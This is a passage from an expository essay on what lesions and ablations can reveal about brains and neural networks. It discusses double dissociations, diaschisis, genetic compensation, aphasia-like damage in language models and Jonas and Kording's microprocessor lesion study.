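The crossover argument also assumes that more of a capacity never hurts performance. This assumption can fail in a game-playing agent with a single internal level of caution. At its normal level, the agent avoids 90% of hazards and collects 90% of coins in time. One ablation removes a signal that raises caution, and the agent then avoids only 50% of hazards but still collects 90% of coins. Another removes a signal that lowers caution, and the agent still avoids 90% of hazards but moves too slowly and collects only 50% of coins. Together, the ablations produce a double dissociation even though both act on the same level of caution.

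In 1988, Dunn and Kirsner, who later wrote the editorial *What can we infer from double dissociations?* (2003), proposed a stricter test called a reversed association. It requires the two scores to move in opposite directions between some conditions and in the same direction between others. Kadlec and van Rooij accept that this is enough to infer at least two processes. In the caution example, a third ablation that lowered both scores to 50% would meet the test, because no single level of caution could make the agent both reckless and slow. But the third ablation might have damaged the agent's vision, in which case the two processes could be caution and vision rather than separate mechanisms for hazards and coins.

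In 1995 the psychologist David Plaut produced a double dissociation between concrete and abstract words in a network that had no separate modules for them. The network learned to get from a word's spelling to its meaning. Forward connections carried activity from spelling to meaning, and recurrent connections fed activity back and helped the network settle on a meaning. Concrete words had more semantic features than abstract ones. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that concrete words therefore made better use of the recurrent connections and depended less on the forward ones. As a result, damage to the forward connections impaired abstract words more, and damage to the recurrent connections impaired concrete words more. A researcher following the standard reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the network had a separate module for each kind of word.

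A researcher could have correctly concluded from the double dissociation that the two sets of connections contributed differently to the two kinds of word. More troubling, random damage to the *same* set of connections could produce either deficit. The method of damage probably doesn't explain this. *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* reports that Plaut and Shallice had found equivalent deficits whether they cut connections, removed units or added noise in the earlier reading model on which Plaut built.

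Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, object mainly that double dissociations can arise by chance. They simulated a network with a single route and a single mechanism and still found apparent double dissociations, which they attribute to the tails of a bell curve. If someone randomly damages many copies of a network, most copies will do about equally badly on two kinds of item, but a few will happen to do much worse on one kind, and a few on the other. A researcher who sees only those extremes will find a double dissociation. Neuropsychologists are vulnerable to this because they write up the unusual patients.

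Better statistics solve part of the problem. *Wanted* (Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray, 2003) sets out formal criteria for a dissociation in a single patient, with tests that allow for a small control group. In simulations, the criteria rarely misclassified a healthy person as having a dissociation. They protect against mistaking normal variation for a deficit, but they don't show how often random damage to a single mechanism would produce the same pattern, which was Juola and Plunkett's concern.

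Connections between regions create a separate difficulty, because damage to one region changes activity in others. Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000), in *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions*, simulated damage to parts of the network linking the thalamus and cortex and tracked where activity fell. They found that every conventional kind of inference from lesions, including double dissociation, readily led to assigning functions to the wrong structures. In related work on the systems that turn an animal towards a stimulus, Young and colleagues reproduced paradoxical lesion effects, which contradict the usual logic for assigning functions to structures.

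Suppose that region A feeds region C, which performs task 1, while B feeds D, which performs task 2. Damaging A and B separately produces a double dissociation. A researcher who concluded that A and B perform the tasks would be right that the mechanisms are separate but wrong about where they are. Sometimes even the conclusion that the mechanisms are separate is wrong. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes a simple electrical system, much like Gregory's radio, whose parts the researchers damaged systematically. The paper concludes that a double dissociation in a system built from modules typically won't reveal what those modules are.

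### Evidence to weigh among theories

Davies accepts nearly all of these counterexamples but denies that they refute the practice. On this view, neuropsychologists, like other scientists, infer the best explanation of a pattern rather than deduce modules from it. Teuber did make a stronger claim, calling double dissociation "what is needed for conclusive proof", but Lawrence Weiskrantz was already pointing out in 1968 that it was logically insufficient.

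The defence is easiest to assess as a calculation. Let "separate" and "shared" stand for two theories about a pair of tasks. After someone observes a double dissociation,

new odds of separate over shared = old odds × P(pattern | separate) / P(pattern | shared).

If the pattern has a probability of 0.6 with separate mechanisms and 0.2 with a shared one, observing it triples the odds of separate mechanisms. Plaut's network is a reason to raise the probability with a shared mechanism. If that probability is 0.4, the pattern still favors separate mechanisms, but it raises the odds by a factor of only 1.5. K.F. was such strong evidence because the case was almost impossible under the leading theory of memory.

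Ptak, Doganci and Bourgeois (2021), in *From Action to Cognition*, offer another defence, arguing that lesion studies have mainly identified the parts of a mental function rather than the brain areas that house them. They point out that many researchers paid little attention to the exact site of the damage. This answers Young and colleagues fairly well for psychology, but it is less helpful for ablation research, where the claim is usually about a particular channel, head or feature.

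### Controls for an ablation study

Researchers who ablate networks have some advantages over neuropsychologists. H.M. and K.F. were different people, so comparing them requires assuming that their memory systems had the same structure before the damage. Researchers who ablate networks can get both halves of a double dissociation from the same network, and can run as many random ablations as they like. The objections suggest four controls.

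**Matched difficulty.** Two tasks can differ in difficulty even when the intact network scores equally on both. In the example with one capacity, the intact system performs both tasks perfectly, and the difference between needing 80 and needing 40 appears only after damage. Researchers can match difficulty better by damaging the network unselectively in increasing amounts, with noise or random ablations, and choosing tasks whose scores fall at a similar rate. Comparisons of reasoning with factual recall, such as those for value neurons in language models, need this check because a long chain of reasoning has more places to go wrong.

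Shallice's loophole arises when one lesion is more severe than the other. Removing the same number of units from A and B may not make the lesions equally severe, because the network may depend on some units far more than others. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), which compares the effects of ablations on a language model's comprehension and production, instead measures severity by how far an ablation shifts the model's probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). This measure favours neither ability, but it didn't make the comparison sound. The paper withdraws its index of selectivity because the index depended on the scales of the two scores. It also withdraws a statistic for how closely the abilities are linked, because a term common to both scores explained it.

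**Selection and testing need separate data.** Suppose that no channel has a selective effect, and a researcher ablates 128 channels one at a time, running each ablated agent 200 times on each of two tasks with a success rate of about 50%. Sampling error alone gives the difference between the two success rates a standard deviation of about five percentage points. The largest of the 128 differences in each direction will typically be about 2.6 standard deviations from zero, so one channel will seem to affect task 1 more by about 13 points, and another will seem to affect task 2 more by about as much. On new runs, both differences should shrink to around zero. New runs cannot rule out the accident that Juola and Plunkett describe, in which a random lesion really does impair one task more in that particular network. To check for that, the researcher needs to compare the chosen components with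 many random sets of the same size, and preferably repeat the experiment in a network trained from a different random start.

A second ablation should have the reverse effect of the first, so that each ablation leaves performance better than the other does on one of the two tasks, as Shallice's stricter condition requires. Researchers came close to this design when they edited an agent in the video game CoinRun to blind it to particular hazards. A third ablation that impairs performance on both tasks would also help rule out the possibility that a single quantity, such as caution, explains both effects.

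### Language models with symptoms of aphasia

Several experiments in 2026 applied the logic of lesion studies to language models by damaging them and scoring them for aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Two of them targeted Broca's aphasia, which is halting speech with broken grammar, and Wernicke's aphasia, which is fluent speech that makes little sense. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* (Ramminger, Peper and Wendt, 2023) gives the contrast between impaired production and impaired comprehension as a prototype of double dissociation. It also cites the physician Kurt Goldstein's observation that real lesions rarely abolish one function and leave the others intact.

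Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, tried to produce Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia in two language models. OLMo is a conventional model, and OLMoE is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. They trained copies of both models on transcripts from people with one type of aphasia or the other and noted which components contributed most to that training. They then disabled up to 2% of the components, starting with those most closely linked to one type, and gave the models a text-only version of a clinical test. Targeted lesions lowered the score more than random lesions of the same size.

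That comparison controls for the amount removed, but the main outcome was one overall score from 0 to 100, which measures severity. A double dissociation needs at least two scores. In OLMo the Broca and Wernicke lesions led to similar scores, and in OLMoE the Wernicke lesion did more damage. Neither result shows that the lesions impaired different abilities. The evidence for different types of aphasia comes from example answers to the question "How are you today?" OLMoE with a Broca lesion replied only "Yes". The test's threshold for aphasia also means little here, because it counts any score below 93.8 as aphasia and the intact models scored between 93.97 and 94.82.

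*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) gives a much clearer test of whether the types are separate. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish normal speech, types of aphasia and machine gibberish, using people's retellings of Cinderella and their instructions for making a sandwich. They then ablated a model's attention heads one at a time and ranked them by how much each ablation made the answer resemble the target type. They added heads to the lesion until the classifier gave the target a probability above 50%, then restored any heads that weren't needed. Across 11 models, the search succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target. Human experts checked some of the damaged models' answers and agreed with the classifier on 90% of them.

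The apparent selectivity disappeared on new prompts. Fifty of the 54 lesions still increased the number of aphasic features in the models' writing, but lesions aimed at Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia produced the intended type in only 1 of 184 new answers. The classifier could still recognise the types outside the original tasks. When the researchers added a direction derived from patients' transcripts to the activity of intact models, the classifier found the intended type in 67 of 153 new answers.

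The Broca and Wernicke lesions also overlapped heavily. For a given model and task, a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion were also in the other, and overall the lesions shared three times as many heads as expected by chance. Removing a head that made an answer more Broca-like usually also made it more Wernicke-like. The paper concludes that researchers can isolate language functions in discrete but entangled circuits. The failure on new prompts fits better with general damage to language and a search that found the one answer where the damage resembled the target.

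*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* avoids that search by choosing components in advance. The researchers zeroed 25% to 100% of the weights in one matrix of one layer at a time, in five models with about a billion parameters each. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 112,426 outputs for symptoms. The researchers mainly compared lesions to attention with lesions to the feed-forward parts, which process each position in the text separately, and matched the lesions for model, layer and fraction of weights removed.

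In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, feed-forward and attention lesions produced symptoms at similar rates, with at least one symptom in 59.4% and 56.8% of answers respectively, but the symptoms differed. Feed-forward lesions tended to make answers vague, formulaic or off topic, while attention lesions disproportionately affected fluency and the sound structure of words. The difference across the whole symptom profile was small, at 3.7 percentage points, or 8.1 when the researchers removed the entire matrix. It persisted when they compared lesions that caused similar numbers of symptoms, although the paper acknowledges that the matching on overall impact was imperfect. This is reasonable evidence that the two parts contribute differently, but the difference is one of degree and falls well short of one lesion sparing an ability that the other impairs.

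The same scoring of 6,000 human texts, 5,000 of them from people with aphasia, gave a very different picture:

| Symptom | Human texts | Language model outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

Some of the repetition may have occurred because the models always output the most probable next token. The symptoms also combined differently in the models than in people. In a smaller set of texts that speech-language pathologists had scored, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in the human texts, but only three did in the models' outputs. Fifty of 306 human texts matched a classical aphasia syndrome, but none of 255 model outputs did.

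The match is closer for picture naming. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) added noise to the weights of LLaVA, a model that accepts images, and compared its naming errors with those of 278 people with aphasia. They tested 4,000 settings 50 times each, varying the layer, the share of units affected and the strength of the noise. For 97.8% of the patients, at least one run matched the frequencies of six or more of seven kinds of response, within the variation expected when someone takes the test twice. For 79.5%, at least one run matched all seven.

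With 200,000 runs to choose from, we should expect some good matches. Yang and colleagues therefore drew five settings at random and found that at least one matched a patient on six or more categories 34.9% of the time. When they shuffled the frequencies so that each kind of error varied independently, the figure was still 25.8%. The way errors occur together in the damaged model evidently helps, but much of the match doesn't depend on it. The model also made far too few formal errors, in which someone says a real word that sounds like the right one, such as "mat" for "cat". Even at the most susceptible layer, these made up at most 8.4% of responses, compared with about 38% in patients who mainly made this kind of error.

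A model can make errors as often as a patient does but on different pictures. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, tested for this with 88 patients and 175 pictures. They reasoned that LLaVA handles the meanings of words but has no stage that assembles their sounds, so its errors should fall on the same pictures as patients' errors only when the errors don't depend on sound. For six of eight kinds of response, LLaVA's rates on individual pictures correlated with patients' rates at 0.32 to 0.50. The correlations were 0.11 for formal errors (real words that sound like the target) and 0.08 for invented words unlike the target, neither distinguishable from zero.

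Predicting errors from a known gap in the model is a better test than searching for resemblance, but the boundary between error types is less sharp than the counts suggest. The 95% intervals for the correlations overlap, running from 0.17 to 0.46 for semantic errors, such as "dog" for "cat", and from −0.04 to 0.26 for formal errors. Invented words that *do* sound like the target also correlated with patients' errors, at 0.35, and the prediction had left that category open. The earlier naming study had found that damage readily makes LLaVA produce such words, which suggests that the model has learned something about sound from spelling. Excluding failures to respond, the model's most frequent error on each picture never matched the patients'.

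## Lesions, temporary silencing and gene knockouts in living animals

People with aphasia usually reach a researcher days, weeks or even years after the injury, when the rest of the brain has had time to change. Researchers who work with animals can choose which tissue to remove and how soon to test. They can also silence an area temporarily. *Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018) compares the techniques. Removing tissue by suction often also cuts nerve fibres that only pass through the site. A toxin can kill neurons and spare those fibres. A drug such as muscimol suppresses neurons for a few hours. With optogenetics, researchers genetically alter chosen neurons so that light switches them on or off within milliseconds.

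Lasting damage and temporary disruption can lead to opposite conclusions about what a brain area does. Bell and Bultitude describe such a case in the frontal eye fields, which help to control gaze. People with lasting damage there are worse at holding back eye movements, but magnetic pulses that briefly disrupt the same area make people better at it.

### A skill that survives a lesion but not a drug

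Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015), in *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing*, trained rats to press a lever twice, about 700 milliseconds apart, for a reward. Each rat settled on its own precise sequence of movements. The researchers then destroyed the motor cortex, which most neuroscientists thought produced such learned movements. On the first day of training after the lesion, the rats performed their individual sequences as before. Rats that lost their motor cortex before training never acquired such a sequence. Ölveczky (2015), whose laboratory ran the study, reports that this comparison involved 15 intact and 11 lesioned rats. Kawai and colleagues suggest that the motor cortex "tutors" circuits deeper in the brain, which can then perform the skill without it. In Harvard Gazette's *Creatures of habit* (2015), Ölveczky says the team had assumed the opposite.

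The same laboratory then got a different result with a drug. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy, Wolff and colleagues injected muscimol into the motor cortex of five rats that had learned the task, and tested them about an hour and a half later. The rats performed much worse, even though the researchers injected only the hemisphere that controls the dominant paw and estimate that the drug reached far less tissue than the lesions had destroyed. One rat had a clear deficit even on the lowest dose. The researchers later destroyed that rat's motor cortex and, ten days after the operation, found no effect on the skill.

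Here the smaller removal did more harm, although Lashley's law of mass action predicts that it would do less. In five other rats, the skill also broke down when Otchy and colleagues stimulated the motor cortex with light for as little as 50 milliseconds. The stimulation was too weak to make a resting rat move.

### Two readings of a deficit that fades

One explanation is that the intact rat uses its motor cortex to perform the skill, and other circuits take over in the days after a lesion. The drug would then be the better test of how the normal brain works, because it leaves other circuits no time to compensate.

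Alternatively, other circuits may have been performing the skill all along. The motor cortex normally sends them activity, and suddenly losing it could disrupt them until they adjust. Neurologists call such a remote effect of local damage diaschisis. If this explanation is right, a lesion gives a better answer than temporary silencing, provided that the researcher waits for the other circuits to recover. Gregory's radio howled because removing a part disrupted the rest in a similar way, but a brain may readjust within days.

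Otchy and colleagues distinguish two roles an area can play. An instructive area contributes information or a computation that the rest of the system can't get elsewhere. A permissive area only has to be active for the behaviour to occur. A use claim can be true of a permissive area, since the intact animal relies on its activity from moment to moment, but a function claim that the area stores or computes the skill would be false.

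Nobody had mapped the circuits behind the rats' skill, so Otchy and colleagues turned to the zebra finch, whose song circuits are well known. A small nucleus called Nif sends excitatory input to another called HVC, which sets the timing of the song. Five birds with Nif destroyed on both sides sang normally when they resumed singing two days later. Five other birds received muscimol in Nif and usually sang within 20 minutes, but their song resembled a young bird's babbling. Adult birds produce similar sounds after losing HVC. Injecting the same dose just above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the drug had not disrupted the song by leaking into HVC.

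The researchers then recorded HVC's activity while destroying Nif on one side of the brain. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of the targeted nucleus, HVC's activity dropped at once and recovered over several hours. The birds resumed singing after about 1.3 hours. Some of their first songs were badly degraded, but by the second day the song was back to normal. By the third day, HVC's activity during song differed from its original pattern no more than normal drift in the recordings would explain. HVC's activity changed more in birds that had lost more of Nif (the correlation between damage and similarity to the original pattern was −0.91), which makes it unlikely that the electric current alone caused the disturbance.

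Otchy and colleagues simulated how this recovery could work, modelling HVC as a chain in which each group of neurons sets off the next. Without input from Nif, many neurons no longer reached their firing threshold, so activity travelled more slowly and often died out before the end of the chain. When each neuron gradually adjusted its threshold to restore its usual level of activity, the chain ran to the end again. As the model predicted, birds sang more slowly and broke off early just after the lesion.

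For Nif, this is good evidence of diaschisis. The evidence for the rats' motor cortex is weaker because it is mainly behavioural. Disturbing Nif's input to HVC does not always spoil the song. *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* reports that 200-millisecond pulses of light on Nif's nerve endings in HVC left the song unchanged in four birds, although similar stimulation altered HVC's activity under anaesthetic.

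### Mice that need another try

In *Sensation, movement and learning in the absence of barrel cortex*, Hong, Lacefield and colleagues (2018) trained mice to detect a pole with a single whisker and lift a paw from a lever for water. The researchers then used light to silence the barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers, blocking about 95% of the firing of its excitatory neurons. During silencing, ten mice did worse but still beat chance. They moved their whiskers less vigorously and needed stronger contact before they responded. The same light made no difference to seven mice that lacked the light-sensitive protein needed for the silencing.

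Destroying the barrel cortex in 11 mice caused a similar deficit the next day, but they had recovered completely by the second session. Their performance fell to chance when the researchers trimmed the whisker, so they still relied on touch, and they weren't compensating by pressing harder against the pole. The barrel cortex was not needed for learning the task either. Of 14 mice that lost it beforehand, 9 learned the task, compared with 11 of 17 intact mice.

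Another eight mice rested for three days after the lesion and still did badly in their first session, then improved over the following ones. They therefore needed renewed exposure to the task to recover. Hong and colleagues ask whether the finches also needed failed attempts at singing to recover. The birds in the recording experiment sang while they recovered. But the birds with Nif destroyed on both sides did not sing on the first day and sounded normal when they resumed, which counts against a need for practice.

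The mice's need for exposure suggests relearning, but those tested the day after the lesion improved abruptly between sessions, with no sign of gradual learning within them. Hong and colleagues think this jump and the partial deficit raise the possibility of a temporary disturbance, though they don't rule out redundancy. Also damaging the dorsolateral striatum, a deeper structure, prevented recovery in eight mice, but the striatum could have been supporting the task all along or have taken over after the cortical lesion. Damaging the striatum alone would help to decide, because mice with an intact barrel cortex should manage without it if it only takes over after cortical damage.

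### Half an hour without the hippocampus

The disagreement over timing also matters for theories of memory. In a standard experiment, a mouse receives a shock in a chamber and later freezes when it is put back there. Hippocampal lesions made a day after training impair this memory, while lesions made several weeks later often spare it. Many neuroscientists concluded that the memory gradually comes to depend on the cortex instead of the hippocampus.

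Goshen, Brodsky and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamics of Retrieval Strategies for Remote Memories*, silenced a part of the hippocampus called CA1 with light. When they did so only during the test, mice trained four weeks earlier froze for 14% of the time, compared with 70% for control mice. The next day, without the light, the same mice remembered the chamber about as well as the controls did. The researchers then tested whether the *length* of the silencing mattered:

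| Age of the memory | When the light was on | Freezing, CA1 silenced | Freezing, controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | During the test only | 27% | 73% |
| 4 weeks | From 30 minutes before the test | 68% | 70% |
| 1 day | From 30 minutes before the test | 4% | 32% |

Silencing CA1 for longer impaired the old memory less. The light was evidently still working after half an hour, since it blocked the one-day-old memory. The mice from the second row again froze much less than the controls (28% against 56%) when the researchers briefly silenced CA1 the following day.

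Goshen and colleagues conclude that the hippocampus normally helps to retrieve old memories, and that other structures can take over within half an hour. Suzuki and Naya (2011), in *Two Routes for Remembering the Past*, also take the result to show that the hippocampus makes a critical contribution. But diaschisis could produce the same result. The old memory might be stored entirely in the cortex, which is disturbed when the hippocampus is suddenly silenced but recovers within 30 minutes.

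In a control test, mice with CA1 silenced still froze at a tone they had learned to fear, so the light did not disrupt fear or freezing in general. It could still have disturbed the areas that hold memories of places. Goshen and colleagues also link CA1 to the recruitment of the anterior cingulate cortex, an area important for old memories, but we would expect less activity there under either explanation. The comparison in the second row also used only four silenced mice and three controls.

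In *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, Reardon (2015) reports that Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of optogenetics and corresponding author on the hippocampus study, was not surprised that temporary and permanent manipulations differed in the work on rats and finches. He said the brain works on several time scales, so any one manipulation may show only part of how it works.

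### Evidence that separates the readings

Recovery by itself is compatible with both explanations. Other observations fit one better than the other:

| Test | Expected if another area takes over | Expected if the removal disturbs downstream areas |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold practice after the lesion | No recovery, unless a ready-made stand-in exists | Recovery is possible |
| Record the downstream areas | A new pattern of activity, or activity in a new place | Activity changes suddenly, then regains its old pattern |
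| Remove only the suspected stand-in | Little or no deficit | A deficit, because this area does the work |
| Supply steady artificial input in place of the lost area | Little immediate benefit | Some of the behaviour returns |

Withholding practice can rule out relearning but not redundancy. Goshen and colleagues suppose that other structures can already retrieve the old memory, in which case the mice would not need practice. Recordings provide more information, and they are why the case for diaschisis is stronger in finches than in rats or mice. Yet Watkins de Jong et al. (2023) point out that researchers who use optogenetics often don't record neurons, or record only at the site they illuminate.

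Removing both a brain region and its stand-in is the living-brain equivalent of the double ablation in the two-unit system. Bell and Bultitude discuss an eye-movement example in which losing either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus (a structure in the midbrain) causes a temporary deficit, while losing both causes a lasting one. This suggests that each can perform much of the other's function.

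A deficit that lasts despite practice is harder to attribute to diaschisis. Mizes, Lindsey and colleagues (2024), in *The role of motor cortex in motor sequence execution*, trained rats to press three levers in a set order. Six rats that had practised a single sequence until it was automatic largely kept it after losing their motor cortex. Seven others had learned to follow lights that indicated the next lever, or to repeat a sequence the lights had just shown. After the lesion, their success rate was statistically indistinguishable from chance (about one in twelve), and a month of further training did not restore it. They could still press single levers without difficulty. Even a lasting deficit can come from a disturbance of intact tissue, though. In the Sprague effect, a second lesion restores visual behaviour that the first abolished.

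More surprisingly, rats that practised one automatic sequence alongside the flexible task needed their motor cortex for the automatic sequence too. A rat's need for the motor cortex can therefore depend on what else it has learned, even when the movements are the same. Mizes and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a simple neural network. They suggest that deeper circuits can take over a sequence only when each movement reliably predicts the next, and the flexible task breaks that link.

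Differences between tasks may explain other conflicts that seem to come from differences between methods. *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement* reports that suddenly silencing the cortex stops trained animals from reaching for a food pellet. It acknowledges that the speed of the silencing could explain the contrast with Kawai and colleagues. But reaching also requires an animal to aim at an exact location, whereas the lever task mainly requires timing. Results for the barrel cortex vary with the task as well. *A tactile discrimination task to study neuronal dynamics in freely-moving mice* reports that mice need it to judge the width of an opening, while *A rapid whisker-based decision underlying skilled locomotion in mice* reports that lesions there have little effect on how mice clear obstacles while running.

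Silencing particular connections can locate a skill more precisely. Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022), in *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, silenced two inputs to the rat's striatum. Rats needed the input from the motor cortex to learn a movement pattern, but silencing it after learning had no effect on performance. Silencing the input from the thalamus made trained rats revert to the way rats ordinarily press levers, and they could not relearn the task. These results are much stronger evidence that the motor cortex acts as a tutor than a lesion with no effect could be.

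### Mutants that are healthier than they should be

Geneticists face a similar puzzle. They can disable a gene with a permanent mutation or temporarily reduce its output, which they call a knockdown. In zebrafish, they often do a knockdown with a morpholino, a synthetic molecule that leaves the DNA unchanged and binds to the gene's messenger RNA, the copy from which a cell makes protein.

In *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns* (2015), Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues compared the two methods on *egfl7*, a gene active in the cells that line blood vessels. Knockdown caused severe vessel defects, while mutants had no obvious defects. *Genotype to Phenotype* explains that many geneticists suspected morpholinos, the molecules used for knockdown, of causing such defects through toxic side effects. Rossi and colleagues tested this by giving the morpholino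 to the mutants. If it were toxic, it should have harmed the mutants as much as their normal siblings, but the mutants were less sensitive to it.

Unlike the fish with the knockdown, the mutants also produced more Emilins, proteins that, like the product of *egfl7*, belong to the material around cells. *Genetic compensation prevents myopathy and heart failure in an in vivo model* describes a similar contrast for the muscle gene *actc1b*. Mutants had very mild muscle defects because a related gene became more active, while a knockdown did not trigger this response and caused severe muscle disease.

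El-Brolosy and colleagues (2019) found that the fish compensate in response to the breakdown of faulty messenger RNA, not to the missing protein. Many mutations introduce a premature stop signal into the messenger RNA, and the cell breaks down the faulty copies. *A novel role for mutant mRNA degradation in triggering transcriptional adaptation* investigates how this breakdown makes related genes more active. The decisive comparison used another *egfl7* mutant that produced no defective RNA. It did not compensate and had strong defects in its blood vessels, as Max Planck PhDnet's *Nature favours Nonsense* (2019) describes. Disabling the same gene can therefore leave a fish healthy or badly impaired, depending on whether the mutant produces defective RNA.

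*Genetic compensation*, an earlier review, reports a related finding on two mutations in the same part of the zebrafish gene *mt2*. Fish with the milder defects broke down more of the faulty RNA, and reducing the breakdown made their defects worse. In *Fine-Tuning Amyloid Precursor Protein Expression through Nonsense-Mediated mRNA Decay*, researchers found the compensation response in human nerve cells only at an early stage of development. *Repurposing of the enhancer-promoter communication underlies the compensation of Mesp2 by Mesp1* describes a different mechanism in mice, in which a gene's neighbour compensates for its loss through a change in how stretches of DNA control the two genes.

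A healthy mutant is thus poor evidence that normal animals don't use the gene. In the *egfl7* experiments, the permanent removal was the misleading one, because the mutation changed the rest of the system as well as eliminating the protein. In the finches, the temporary removal was misleading, so a method isn't trustworthy just because it is fast or permanent.

### What remains when the weights are fixed

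A trained network whose weights stay fixed lacks several of the processes that complicate these experiments:

| Process after removal | Living animal | Network with fixed weights | Network retrained after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons adjust their thresholds or connections | Over hours or days | No | Training adjusts the weights |
| Related genes become more active | After some mutations | No | No |
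| A redundant part supports the behaviour | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Downstream parts receive unusual input | Until they adjust | For as long as the ablation lasts | Until training adapts them |
| The system relearns the behaviour | With practice | No | Possible |

Researchers who ablate a fixed network needn't worry that it has slowly reorganised itself before the test, but they also can't see whether a deficit would fade. If Otchy and colleagues had kept the thresholds in their simulated chain constant, the chain would have continued to stop early, and a researcher might have concluded that Nif stored part of the song. In this respect, an ablation in a fixed network is more like the muscimol injection than the lesion, however long the researcher waits.

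Researchers can also look for a permissive role by recording every downstream unit before and after the ablation, or by using mean ablation, which preserves much of the steady background input while removing the information that varies. If an agent fails under zero ablation but performs normally under mean ablation, the later layers probably depended more on the background level than on the information.

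A network's activity can change even when its weights are fixed. The maze agent with the scrambled memory eventually found its route again without any change to its weights. The mice with CA1 silenced for half an hour may have recovered similarly, through a shift in activity rather than new connections. For an agent with a memory, an average score over an episode can therefore hide a severe early deficit followed by recovery.

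When the component is removed also matters. The rats needed their motor cortex to learn the lever task but not to perform it afterwards. Similarly, an engineer who trains an agent without a module and a researcher who ablates the module from a trained agent could reach opposite conclusions about whether it is needed, and both be right. Retraining after an ablation also lets the agent recover in a way that a fixed network cannot. If the retrained agent plays well, researchers face the same ambiguity as neuroscientists studying an animal that has recovered from a lesion: the agent may never have used the missing component, or it may have learned to do without it.

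## Removing every part of a system that is fully known

It is hard to settle what the rats' motor cortex was doing before the lesion, partly because nobody fully understands how a rat's brain produces two lever presses. An artificial system with known wiring allows a more direct test of lesion inference. Researchers can disable its parts one by one, draw the conclusions a lesion study would normally support, and compare them with how the system works.

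In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) recommends trying neuroscience's methods on neural networks because researchers can record every unit at once and alter any of them. They can't yet do this fully even in the roundworm *C. elegans*. Complete recording also rules out some familiar excuses for baffling results, such as input from a brain region that nobody recorded.

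### Donkey Kong transistors

In the best-known test, Jonas and Kording (*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, 2017) applied popular neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) connect, and built a simulation accurate enough to run old video games.

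Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as three behaviours. They disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the processor could still draw the game's first frame.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.)

The transistors perform simple operations, such as steps in adding two binary numbers, and no operation belongs to a particular game. Yet by the usual reasoning, a transistor whose loss stops only *Donkey Kong* is a Donkey Kong transistor, a finding Jonas and Kording call "grossly misleading". Together with a transistor whose loss stops only *Space Invaders*, it would make a perfect double dissociation. Some transistors presumably mattered to only one of the three games because only that game's start-up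 code relied on them, and a fourth game might rely on them too.

The effect claims here are all true. One could even defend a necessity claim, since the processor can't start *Donkey Kong* with that transistor disabled. The mistake is to infer from this what the transistor is for.

Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor by forcing it permanently on, which can disrupt its neighbours. A failed game may therefore reflect that disruption rather than the loss of the transistor's normal function. The equivalent in a neural network would be to hold a unit at its maximum instead of setting it to zero. The simulator was also too slow to play the games for long, and the test stopped at the first frame, so some of the 1,565 "harmless" transistors may be needed a moment later.

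Jonas and Kording think a better choice of behaviour would have helped. If the processor had repeated a single arithmetic operation, a lesion would have revealed more about the transistors that perform it. But they doubt that locating a function ever amounts to understanding it. Disabling the whole graphics chip might show roughly which functions depend on it, but not how it produces a picture.

### How far a processor resembles a brain

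When Jonas presented the work at an MIT workshop before publication, some in the audience said they had had the same idea years earlier, while others accused him of attacking a straw man. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016) quotes the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, who called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He objected that a brain has many circuits that can take over for one another, and that it may respond differently to the same situation. It also evolved, whereas a small team designed the chip. In a brain "the software is the hardware", while a processor can run any number of programs.

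Brains are more redundant and more variable than the processor, but these differences don't justify relying on single lesions. Redundancy hides a part's contribution, and variability makes any deficit harder to measure, so the processor should have been the easier case.

The point about software is much stronger. *Donkey Kong* and *Space Invaders* differ in their code, which Jonas and Kording left alone. Nobody who knew how processors work would expect a transistor to be devoted to one game. In a brain or a trained network, learning changes the connections, so a part really could be specific to one task. Similar labels in a game-playing agent could therefore be right even though the Donkey Kong label was wrong. But that failure shows that the lesion results would look much the same if those labels were wrong too.

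Jonas and Kording accept that we should be sceptical about generalising from processors to brains. But they argue that the two have much in common, including modules that switch their inputs and outputs, and that a method should work on a simple machine before anyone relies on it for a brain.

Lindsay prefers neural networks because they share more of a brain's basic properties, and also sees an advantage in not knowing beforehand how a trained network solves its task. Researchers who already know the answer may steer a method towards it without noticing. With a trained network, researchers have to test their explanation by using it to predict the result of another experiment.

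### Nineteen neurons playing Space Invaders

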